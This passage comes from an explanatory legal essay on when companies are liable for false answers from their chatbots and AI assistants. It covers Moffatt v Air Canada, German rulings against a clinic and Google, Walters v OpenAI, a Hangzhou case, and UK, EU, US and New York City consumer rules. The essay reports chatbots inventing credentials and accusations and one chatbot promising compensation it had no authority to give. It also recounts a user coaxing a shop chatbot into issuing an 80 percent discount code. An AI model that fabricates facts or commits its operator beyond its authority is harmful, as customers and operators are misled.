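Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It has five elements:

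| What the claimant must prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The company owed the claimant a duty of care | It did, because Moffatt was a consumer dealing with a service provider |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted the 90-day advice |
| The company made the statement negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate |
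| The claimant reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

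The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline was therefore still liable, even though the chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule.

Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms. The airline described the terms but did not file them, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence.

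Damages for misrepresentation aim to put claimants where they would have been without the false statement. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure. Rivers added taxes and fees to that fare and awarded the difference between the result and what Moffatt had paid, 650.88 Canadian dollars. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88, but two arithmetic errors each reduced them by $10. The listed prices of the two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the discounted outbound flight comes to $464.23, not $474.23.

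### How far Moffatt reaches

A small-claims ruling like this one does not bind other courts. Rivers decided it on written evidence, with an employee representing the airline. Much of his reasoning rests on what Air Canada failed to explain or file. A company that produced its contract terms and records of how it tested its assistant would be harder to hold liable.

Air Canada never described how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been a scripted program repeating a badly written text. The statement was Air Canada's either way, but the type of program could affect whether the company was careless. An employee can find a false sentence in a script by reading it, but a few tests could miss a false answer that a language model gives in only one conversation in a thousand. Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would count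 as reasonable care.

The decision doesn't discuss any disclaimer about AI errors, so it only weakly supports the common claim that disclaimers don't protect companies. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because nothing suggested that the chatbot was less accurate than the web page. A company with a visible warning would argue that its customers had reason to doubt the chatbot.

A customer who received a plainly false answer can also lose her claim if relying on it did not cause her loss. By contrast, suppose a customer asks the headphones shop's assistant about returns on day 20, with the box still sealed, and it tells her that she has 60 days. She comes back on day 45, and the shop refuses the return. She has a good claim on the Moffatt elements because she relied on the answer and lost a refund she could have had.

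The customer who asked on day 35, after opening the box, is worse off. If the staff would have refused her return anyway, the false "60 days" did not cause her to lose the refund. She could claim only what she spent because of it, such as the postage for sending the headphones back. To get the refund, she would have to show that the shop had bound itself to the 60 days. A customer who gets a false "no" must instead prove that the staff would have said yes, and no document settles that.

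### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

The closest later ruling on a company's own assistant came on 12 May 2026 from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, one level below Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", are doctors without specialist qualifications. When asked about them in April 2025, the company's website chatbot stated that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Each of the three answers came with an offer to book an appointment.

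A consumer association sued under unfair-competition law for a court order to stop such statements. It did not have to find a patient who had believed them, because the legal test is whether a misleading statement is likely to influence consumers' decisions.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's conduct. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company could control and used to talk to customers. Aesthetify's repair was good evidence of that control. After the association complained, the company had its contractor add an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and a filter that removed the word from replies.

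The company also pointed out that the chatbot drew only on its web pages and lists of common questions, none of which called the directors specialists. The court did not accept this as an excuse, because prospective patients were bound to ask about qualifications, a chatbot could obviously hallucinate an answer, and the company could have added its filter before launch. The website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic held specialist titles, so the model may have attributed one of those titles to the wrong doctor.

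Lastly, Aesthetify argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles. The judges found no general experience to support this. They thought many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they see machines as less error-prone than people. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted the answers.

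Most Americans in the survey by Kelley and colleagues knew that AI makes mistakes, which casts some doubt on the judges' explanation. But people seldom check its answers, which supports the court's result.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for a breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It left open whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. The court allowed a further appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

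DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm ruling with Moffatt and points to early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. That fairly describes how both rulings decide whose statement it is, but they differ on fault. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada lacked reasonable care. The Hamm court treated the misleading answers as Aesthetify's own breach and discussed care only in case its main reasoning was wrong. A company that had tested its assistant thoroughly might therefore avoid liability in a case like Moffatt's but not in one like Aesthetify's.

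### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled against Google in a case brought by two related publishing companies. In January 2026, people who searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, got an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and linked them to unrelated firms. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

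Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine does not have to act until someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not cover the overviews, because they were Google's own statements. Google's system had summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and arranged them under its own headings. Some of the claims, such as the link to the other firms, appeared in none of the sources.

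The judges also considered what would happen if, under the old rule, Google had to remove only obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made, so nobody would be held responsible for a false claim that took some work to disprove. Unlike a search engine judging a stranger's web page, Google could also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it was based on.

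At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that liability for a statement generally remains even if users could disprove it through further research. German press law protects people against false headlines that make sense on their own, since many readers see only the front page. The judges applied the same reasoning to an overview that readers can understand without opening its sources. They added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

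Munich Regional Court I did not rule on whether a visible warning would have been enough, because the overview had none. According to the English translation of the judgment, the overview made no reference to "any unreliability of the content". The page labelled the overview as AI, and a menu behind three dots opened a box with further information about the source, but the court gave neither any weight as a warning. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* correctly presents the lack of a visible warning as part of the court's reasoning. A company that displayed one prominently could try to argue that its case is different, though it would still have to answer the point about usefulness.

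The judgment is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers only had to make their case credible, and they received no damages. Google said it would appeal. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that two of the publishers' complaints failed. One concerned a statement that appeared in neither overview. The other concerned an alleged link to a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it true.

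Vetrugno argues that German courts are converging on the view that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for what the system produces. He cites the Munich and Hamm rulings and decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg. The agreement is striking because the courts applied different laws, but it is still at an early stage. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, and the Hamm ruling is going to the Federal Court of Justice.

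### Walters v. OpenAI

The strongest ruling in favour of warnings comes from a state court in Georgia, which dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers firearms, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he gave it and that the lawsuit came after its "knowledge cutoff date", according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. After further attempts, it invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

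Riehl did not believe the accusation. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers, and had the real complaint to compare with the summary. Within about 90 minutes, he established that the accusation was false.

The court gave three independent reasons for rejecting Walters's claim. One was that a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have done so without checking. The court relied on the specific warnings about the link and the date, as well as OpenAI's general notices.

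Walters had also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the chatbot would sometimes be wrong. The court said this argument would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were, and that Walters had produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI had known the statement was false or had recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had worked hard to reduce errors and warn users about them, and Walters offered no evidence to rebut this.

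The remaining reason was that Walters had suffered no loss, which he admitted when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. He also had not requested a retraction, as he had to do to be eligible for punitive damages.

The warnings helped OpenAI on two of the three grounds, the meaning of the statement and the care the company had taken. But the claim would have failed even without them, because Walters had no damages to recover. Law professor Eric Goldman concludes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such a weak case offers only limited guidance. He observes that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if general disclaimers were enough to defeat defamation claims. According to a July 2026 article on the media-law blog Inforrm, judges may give disclaimers less weight as people trust AI more and build it into their work.

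At least one later American claim has gone further. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation over false statements by an AI system, and in July 2026 Google failed to get the suit dismissed, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. Google now has to defend the case, but the ruling does not mean that it is liable.

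### When a chatbot's promise binds the company

A misrepresentation claim compensates a customer for relying on a false statement, while contract law can go further and make the company honor a promise. If a shop's assistant says "Our return period is 60 days", it is describing an existing rule, but "I've extended your return period to 60 days" is a promise, and a court may have to decide whether the assistant could make it on the shop's behalf.

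Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is what a company has allowed its representative to do, from apparent authority, which is what the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to think the representative may do. If a sales clerk offers a discount that the manager has secretly forbidden, the shop may still have to honour it, because it put the clerk behind the counter and the customer could not have known about the ban. The clerk can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the customer's impression has to come from the shop's conduct.

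Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply apparent authority to support chatbots because companies give them a branded window and an official role, and customers cannot see which promises the company has authorised. Companies can also monitor their chatbots and limit what they offer. Hinojosa rejects the objection that liability would slow innovation, arguing that the public should not subsidise a technology that works only by shifting its costs to customers. She would not let companies avoid liability with a standard disclaimer, because it would undermine the reliance that the doctrine exists to protect.

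On this view, the customer who missed the return deadline because she was in hospital would have a good case if the assistant granted her an extra day, even though only the shop's staff may do so. She asked through the channel the shop provides for returns, and a support employee could plausibly grant one extra day. If she then paid to post the headphones back, the shop would struggle to argue that she should have known about its internal rule.

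The customer has a much weaker case in Hinojosa's own example. According to an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, someone spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80 percent, the chatbot generated a code. The ordering system didn't accept the code, so the customer put it in the comments on an order worth more than £8,000 and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. No court ruled on the dispute, but common-law courts generally do not let buyers enforce an offer that they knew, or must have known, was a mistake. The company would find it far harder to refuse a 10 percent discount that the chatbot had offered unprompted.

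If the assistant promises a 60-day return period before the customer buys, the promise may become part of the sale. In common-law countries, a promise made after the sale usually binds the shop only if the customer gives something in return or has relied on it in a way that would make it unfair for the shop to back out. The customer who asked on day 35 had already bought, so her claim is weaker unless the promise led her to do something she would not otherwise have done.

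Apparent authority also fits software awkwardly, because the doctrine developed for human agents. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply it without recognising AI as a legal person. Courts that follow Moffatt and treat the chatbot as part of the company's website may not need the doctrine at all, since the chatbot's words are then the company's own, like a price on a product page.

In December 2025, a Chinese court refused to hold a developer to its chatbot's promise. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a user named Liang asked a general chatbot about university admissions and it invented a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

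The court held that an AI system cannot itself make a legally binding promise and that this one was not acting as the developer's agent, representative or messenger. The developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf, Sixth Tone reports. The court also held that Liang could not reasonably read randomly varying AI text as the company's commitment. It found that the developer was not at fault for the false information about the campus, because it had used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy and had displayed conspicuous notices about AI on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

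A shop could not safely rely on this ruling. The court stressed that a general chatbot receives unpredictable questions on every subject, so its developer cannot check every answer. By contrast, a shop's assistant answers a narrow range of questions about the shop's own rules, whose answers the shop knows or can decide. Nobody had invited Liang to negotiate compensation with a chatbot, but a shop does invite customers to arrange returns and refunds through its assistant.

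### What separates the cases

The five main rulings differ in several ways that affect how much a warning could help:

| Case | Who complained | Did the reader believe the statement? | Type of tool | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | The customer who asked | Yes, and bought tickets | Company's own chatbot | None discussed | Airline paid damages |
| Hamm | A consumer association | It did not have to prove this | Company's own chatbot | None; the company relied on general knowledge of AI errors | Order to stop, not final |
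| Munich | Publishers named in the answer | They did not have to prove this | General search engine | None in the text | Preliminary order to stop |
| Walters | A radio host named in the answer | No | General chatbot | Specific and general | Developer won |
| Hangzhou | The user who asked | He disputed the false information | General chatbot | General, in several places | Developer won |

The effect of a warning depends on who was harmed, because only the reader sees it. A customer who reads that an answer may be wrong can protect herself, so a court may find it unreasonable for her to rely on the answer anyway. But the Munich publishers could not stop strangers from searching for them, and a warning would have helped them only if it made those strangers disbelieve the accusation.

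The outcomes in Moffatt and Walters differed largely because Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and spent money relying on it, while Riehl doubted the accusation and checked it. The Georgia court also judged the statement as a reader with Riehl's experience and documents would have understood it. Few customers have used a shop's assistant often enough to know how it fails, and those who ask about its returns policy usually don't have the correct policy in front of them.

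The type of tool matters because a company knows its own rules better than the other subjects its users might ask about. It can more easily prevent errors about them, and customers have more reason to trust its answers. But running a general tool does not protect a developer everywhere, since Google lost in Munich. The claimants also sought different remedies. The German claimants wanted the statements to stop, which did not require proof of a loss, while Walters and Liang wanted money and could not show that they had lost any.

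The warnings in Walters were also unusually informative. A message that the system cannot open a document gives the reader a specific reason to distrust its summary of that document, so it is an uncertainty signal as well as a disclaimer. Air Canada's chatbot could have written, "I can't confirm whether you can claim this fare after travelling. Please check the linked page before you book." If Moffatt had ignored that warning, the tribunal would have had good reason to find his reliance on the chatbot unreasonable.

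A general banner such as "AI can make mistakes" is a harder case. None of the five rulings involved a customer who saw one on a company's own support assistant, believed a false answer anyway and lost money. Such a banner would have given Air Canada something its defence lacked, a reason to trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot. Moffatt could have replied that the airline provided the chatbot to save passengers from searching its pages. The German judges found a similar reply persuasive, but Google and Aesthetify had relied on what users supposedly know about AI, not on a warning that the users had read.

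## Consumer protection rules and terms that exclude liability

A customer who sues over a false answer usually has to show that she reasonably relied on it and lost money. A banner such as "AI can make mistakes" lets the company argue that her reliance was unreasonable. Consumer-protection authorities generally don't have to prove reliance or loss, so the banner is a much weaker defense against them. A court may also refuse to apply a term that excludes the company's liability for its assistant's errors.

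### What the average consumer would do

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices, including giving false or misleading information that is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. In law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Transactional decisions include buying something, keeping it and using a contractual right, so the rule also protects people who have already bought. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has much the same test.

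An authority's case therefore differs from a customer's claim like the one in Moffatt:

| Question | Customer's claim for negligent misrepresentation | Authority's case about a misleading practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must a particular person have believed the answer? | Yes, the claimant | No, a likely effect on the average consumer is enough |
| Must someone have lost money? | Yes | No |
| Must the company have been careless? | Yes | Generally not |
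| How could a disclaimer help? | By making the claimant's reliance unreasonable | By preventing the average consumer from being misled |

In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a false statement to one customer can be a misleading practice under the directive. UPC Magyarország, a Hungarian cable company, had told a subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and he used that date to time his cancellation. The company had made an honest mistake, and the subscriber could have found the correct date himself, but the court held that neither fact mattered. A company whose assistant gives a wrong cancellation date would struggle to argue that its case is different.

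A disclaimer can still matter, because the authority has to consider the whole presentation. If the headphones shop's assistant writes that the returns page has no rule for opened goods, the customer has no false information to act on. A banner, by contrast, leaves "you have 60 days" in place and only adds that it might be wrong. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people who saw such a warning still missed about two thirds of the subtly false answers, and an authority could use evidence like this against the company. The company could reply that customers with a refund at stake are more careful than experiment participants, but it would need evidence.

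These rules also cover errors that nobody is likely to sue over, such as a false "no" that the customer never discovers. An authority can find these errors by testing the assistant or reading its logs, without waiting for a complaint.

### What the UK authority expects of companies

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the UK rules and can fine businesses without first going to court. Its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, covers software that handles queries, processes refunds, recommends products or runs marketing campaigns. The basic principle is that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent.

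The CMA writes that businesses providing customer service "must respond accurately to queries about prices, products and rights", give customers the information they need for an informed decision, and not make it difficult for them to use their rights. An assistant that declines every hard question would avoid false answers but could still break the last of these duties.

The guidance follows an AI agent from purchase to repair. The right-hand column applies it to the shop:

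| Stage | What the CMA expects | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Discuss consumer law with the supplier and check that it has trained the agent properly | Ask how the product handles missing and outdated pages |
| Design | Take account of customers' legal rights and the company's own terms | Separate faulty goods, changes of mind and the shop's own return period |
| Testing | Test before launch and use the results to improve the agent | Include questions about opened goods and late returns |
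| Monitoring | Have someone with appropriate experience regularly review conversations and complaints | Check the time limits and amounts that the assistant gives |
| Repair | Act quickly, especially if many people or vulnerable customers are affected | Remove the holiday page and correct the answer |

The design stage matters because customers have legal rights beyond a shop's returns policy. Under UK law, a customer can generally reject faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. On day 35 that right has usually ended, but she can still demand a repair or a replacement. An assistant that tells a customer with faulty headphones "our return period is over" may quote the shop's policy correctly and still mislead her about her rights.

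The CMA warns about hallucinations and asks for a "human in the loop". Its examples describe regular reviews of conversations, which take much less work than approving every reply. But a small random sample can easily miss a rare error. If one reply in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 replies has a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one error. Reading 600 raises the chance to 95 percent. The shop would do better to read more conversations about refunds and deadlines, where an error costs the customer most.

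A business that breaks consumer law faces a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA also asks businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, but it does not say that either disclosure or a warning about errors can replace accuracy.

This guidance shows how the authority reads the law, but a court could read it differently. For example, the duty to answer "accurately", taken literally, would make every false answer a breach, but the 2024 Act bans misleading information only if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. A wrong return period would almost always meet that test, while a wrong answer about when the shop was founded rarely would.

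### Testing "we are not responsible for AI errors"

Suppose the shop's terms of sale include the sentence "We are not responsible for AI errors." Under UK and EU law, this term does not bind the consumer if it is unfair. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive applies the same test to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, which include nearly all standard terms.

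In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply the test. To find an imbalance, a court compares the consumer's position under the term with her position under ordinary law. To judge good faith, it asks whether a business that treats customers fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

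The shop's term would take away a claim that a customer might otherwise have after relying on a carelessly false answer. The shop would save the cost of employees while customers bore the losses from its assistant's mistakes, which looks like a significant imbalance. A customer would also be unlikely to agree, in a real negotiation, that the shop may misinform her about its own return period without consequences. The term would therefore probably fail the test, at least for answers about the shop's prices and rules.

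Both laws also list examples of terms that may be unfair, including terms that limit a business's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. Lawyers could dispute whether software is an "agent" in this sense, but the list is only illustrative, so a court could find such a term unfair without deciding that.

Narrower wording, such as "Our assistant's suggestions about which headphones will fit you are general guidance", has a better chance because it concerns something the shop can't know for certain. "Only our returns team can extend a return period" is a harder case. If the assistant displays this term in the chat before the customer asks for an exception, she has useful information about who can decide. If the shop hides the term in its terms and conditions and the assistant then grants extensions anyway, the term looks like the listed example about agents' commitments.

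Moving the sentence from the terms to the chat window would not avoid the UK test, because the 2015 Act also covers notices that try to limit a business's liability to consumers. The warning "AI can make mistakes" does not exclude any liability, so a court has no need to strike it out, but it also gives the company no immunity.

In the EU, a company that writes the broadest possible exclusion and expects a court to narrow it risks losing the exclusion entirely. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that national courts must disregard an unfair term, not rewrite it into an acceptable one. A customer who defeats the exclusion must still prove her underlying claim, including that the false answer caused her loss.

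For services, UK law can make the assistant's answer part of the contract. Suppose a phone company's assistant tells a customer that she can cancel free of charge after six months, and she signs up because of that. Under the 2015 Act, what a business tells a consumer about its service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to enter the contract. The company can't use its small print to exclude liability for breaking that term. However, the statement is subject to anything the company told her on the same occasion that qualified it. "I couldn't confirm this for your tariff" next to the answer would clearly qualify it. It is an open question whether a permanent banner would, and a court might well find a banner too general to change the meaning of "free of charge after six months".

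### Singapore's reasonableness test

Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business can exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if it can prove that the term is reasonable. In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), two lawyers apply this test to the same sentence and conclude that courts are unlikely to accept it.

Their main evidence is a September 2025 High Court decision that personally penalised a lawyer for filing case citations invented by an AI tool. The court called the failure to check them "improper, unreasonable and negligent". The lawyers reason that a retailer whose chatbot misleads customers with unchecked statements is arguably negligent too. The analogy is limited because a lawyer has a professional duty to the court and can check each citation before filing, while a retailer's assistant may answer thousands of customers a day. Even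 if no person read each reply, the retailer might show that it had tested the assistant and automatically checked every return period.

Their other argument fits customer service better. The Act restricts terms that let a business provide something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. If a company's assistant promises a refund, the customer expects to receive it, and a term that lets the company refuse would defeat that expectation.

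The lawyers also argue that a disclaimer's reasonableness depends on what the business does, such as linking to its policies and sending high-risk questions to employees. Under the Act, however, the reasonableness of a contract term depends on what the parties knew or should have had in mind when they made the contract. Safeguards that the company adds after a complaint may therefore do little to show that the disclaimer was reasonable in an earlier customer's case.

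### Deception and fine print in the United States

US federal law starts from a similar idea. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances about something important enough to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

According to the agency's 2013 guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. For example, a clear note reading "unopened goods only" qualifies the claim "Returns within 60 days". If the period is actually 30 days, the claim is false, and a note that it may be wrong doesn't change that. The guidance concerns advertisements, so it has to be extended to cover answers about a past purchase, but the same reasoning applies.

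The financial threat is smaller in the US than in the UK. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless it has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the FTC also can't go straight to court for refunds in ordinary deception cases. State consumer laws fill some of the gap, but they differ in what they prohibit, who may sue and whether intent matters.

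American courts are more likely than English ones to enforce exclusion terms. A customer can argue that she never had reasonable notice of the term, or that it is unconscionable, which in most states means showing both an unfair bargaining process and harsh content. Unconscionability is harder to establish than a significant imbalance. Many contracts also require private arbitration, so a court may never examine the term. A term that would probably fail in an English court could therefore defeat an individual claim in the US, though it would not bind the FTC, which is not a party to the contract.

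### What AI-specific rules add

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty, and the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act left that date unchanged. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

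This duty does not cover the accuracy of the answers, so a shop that labels its assistant correctly complies with Article 50 even if the assistant invents return periods. The Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and not to an ordinary returns assistant. The label is also no defence under consumer law, which the Act leaves in place.

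American states have also concentrated on disclosure. Legislators in 37 states have introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The laws that have passed mostly concern safety, particularly for children, and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Few, if any, deal specifically with customer service.

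The EU's revised Product Liability Directive seems more promising for customers. It expressly treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove negligence. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

But the directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. Under its recitals, purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, so a customer who loses a $200 refund because of a false answer cannot recover the money under the directive.

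A different answer from the same assistant could lead to a claim. Suppose the customer writes that her headphones have a swollen battery, the assistant tells her to keep charging them, and they catch fire and burn her hand. The directive covers this kind of injury, but she would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The company might argue that bad advice is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. She could reply that the product is the software that generated the advice, but courts have not yet settled that argument.

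### New York City's proposal

Earlier in 2026, New York City had to take down its own inaccurate business chatbot. On 20 October, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service that target what the city calls "doom loops". Sundaram reports that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology handles all or substantially all of the communication. They would cover old phone menus as well as AI assistants.

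New York City's proposed rules would make it a deceptive trade practice to use an automated customer service system without telling customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that a company that promises customer service would also commit a deceptive and unconscionable practice if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem or answered them with unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information.

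If "repeatedly and unreasonably" also applies to the part about erroneous information, a single false answer of "60 days" would probably not break this rule, but giving the same false answer to every customer might. The city's existing ban on deceptive statements could still cover the single answer. Brinsa reports that in September the department and two other city agencies had already said that a company remains liable for misleading customers even if a chatbot wrote the statement. The proposal would add this principle to the rules, so that using a technology would be no defence to a violation of any law the department enforces.

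The city would presume that a company is breaking the rule if it offers customers no way to reach a person, but the company could try to prove otherwise, so customers would not have an absolute right to reach one. A company would normally provide a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When no employee is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative, such as a contact form or a callback within a stated time.

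Companies would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many automated conversations were resolved without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had already used the system within the previous 72 hours. Brinsa argues that the second figure is a check on the first, since a customer who gives up looks the same on a company's dashboard as one who got help. The second figure would include someone who returns the next day with the same problem, but not the headphones customer who believes that she has 60 days and discovers the error at the counter two weeks later. To count her, the city would have to require companies to audit whether answers were true.

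The city's justification cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which chatbots resolved 58 percent of returns and cancellations but only 17 percent of billing disputes. The survey predates most current assistants, so the percentages may well be out of date. The gap is still plausible, because resolving a billing dispute often requires someone who can authorize a refund.

The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, and violators would also have to compensate the customers they harmed. The total fine depends on how the city counts violations. If 100 customers get the same false answer and each counts as a violation, the total is $344,575. If the city counts the faulty answer once, the fine is $525, which is too small to matter to many companies, and the compensation would matter more.

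The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Commissioner Samuel Levine said the volume of comments would influence when the rule takes effect, and that companies would then get a transition period. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained funding and staff under Levine, a former FTC official.

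Gold writes in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (2026) that the city could be the first place in the country to protect consumers in this way. California may do so sooner. *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (Slashdot, 2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes a right to a human customer service agent from 1 January 2027. The company must provide one within 15 minutes of the request or schedule the conversation within one business day. Such a right helps customers who doubt the assistant's answer but does little for those who believe it, because they have no reason to ask for a person.

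### What businesses say against strict duties

Business groups object to the cost and timing of AI rules, and to liability for occasional mistakes. The US Chamber of Commerce raised all three objections to Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions and conversational AI. These rules aren't specific to customer service, but the same objections would apply to rules that are. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs and plans to issue its final rules shortly before they take effect. He asks for at least twelve months' notice, and for a chance to correct problems before the state treats them as "knowing" or "repeated" violations. He wants those words to mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors.

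The point about isolated errors is partly right, since no company can guarantee that a language model will never misstate a rule, and regulators don't usually step in when an employee misspeaks once. But an AI assistant often repeats its errors, as with the expired holiday page. Giving the company a chance to correct the problem would then protect later customers, but earlier ones would still bear their losses unless the company also had to compensate them.

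Small companies have a separate complaint. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) accepts that New York has real reasons to worry about AI but argues that requiring a city permit for every AI tool sold there would hit startups hardest. The customer-service proposal requires no permit. It would still impose fixed costs, such as counting transfers and repeat contacts, which weigh more on a shop with five employees than on an airline. Levine hopes other cities will copy this proposal, but if they used different definitions, a small online shop might have to keep several sets of figures. A single national or state standard would avoid this duplication without making the requirements less strict.

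Companies could also argue that strict liability for false answers will make assistants refuse too much. This is a real risk if the law punishes only errors. The CMA and New York City reduce that risk by also objecting to service that obstructs customers or fails to respond to them, so a company can't comply by having its assistant refuse every question.

### Whether insurance changes the incentives

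The lawyers in Business Times advise a company to pass some of the cost of false answers to its AI supplier, by getting warranties of accuracy and an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses) for hallucinations. These terms decide which company ultimately pays and do not affect the customer's claim. They can improve the product if the supplier is better able to fix the fault. They would do little about the holiday page, since only the shop can take that down.

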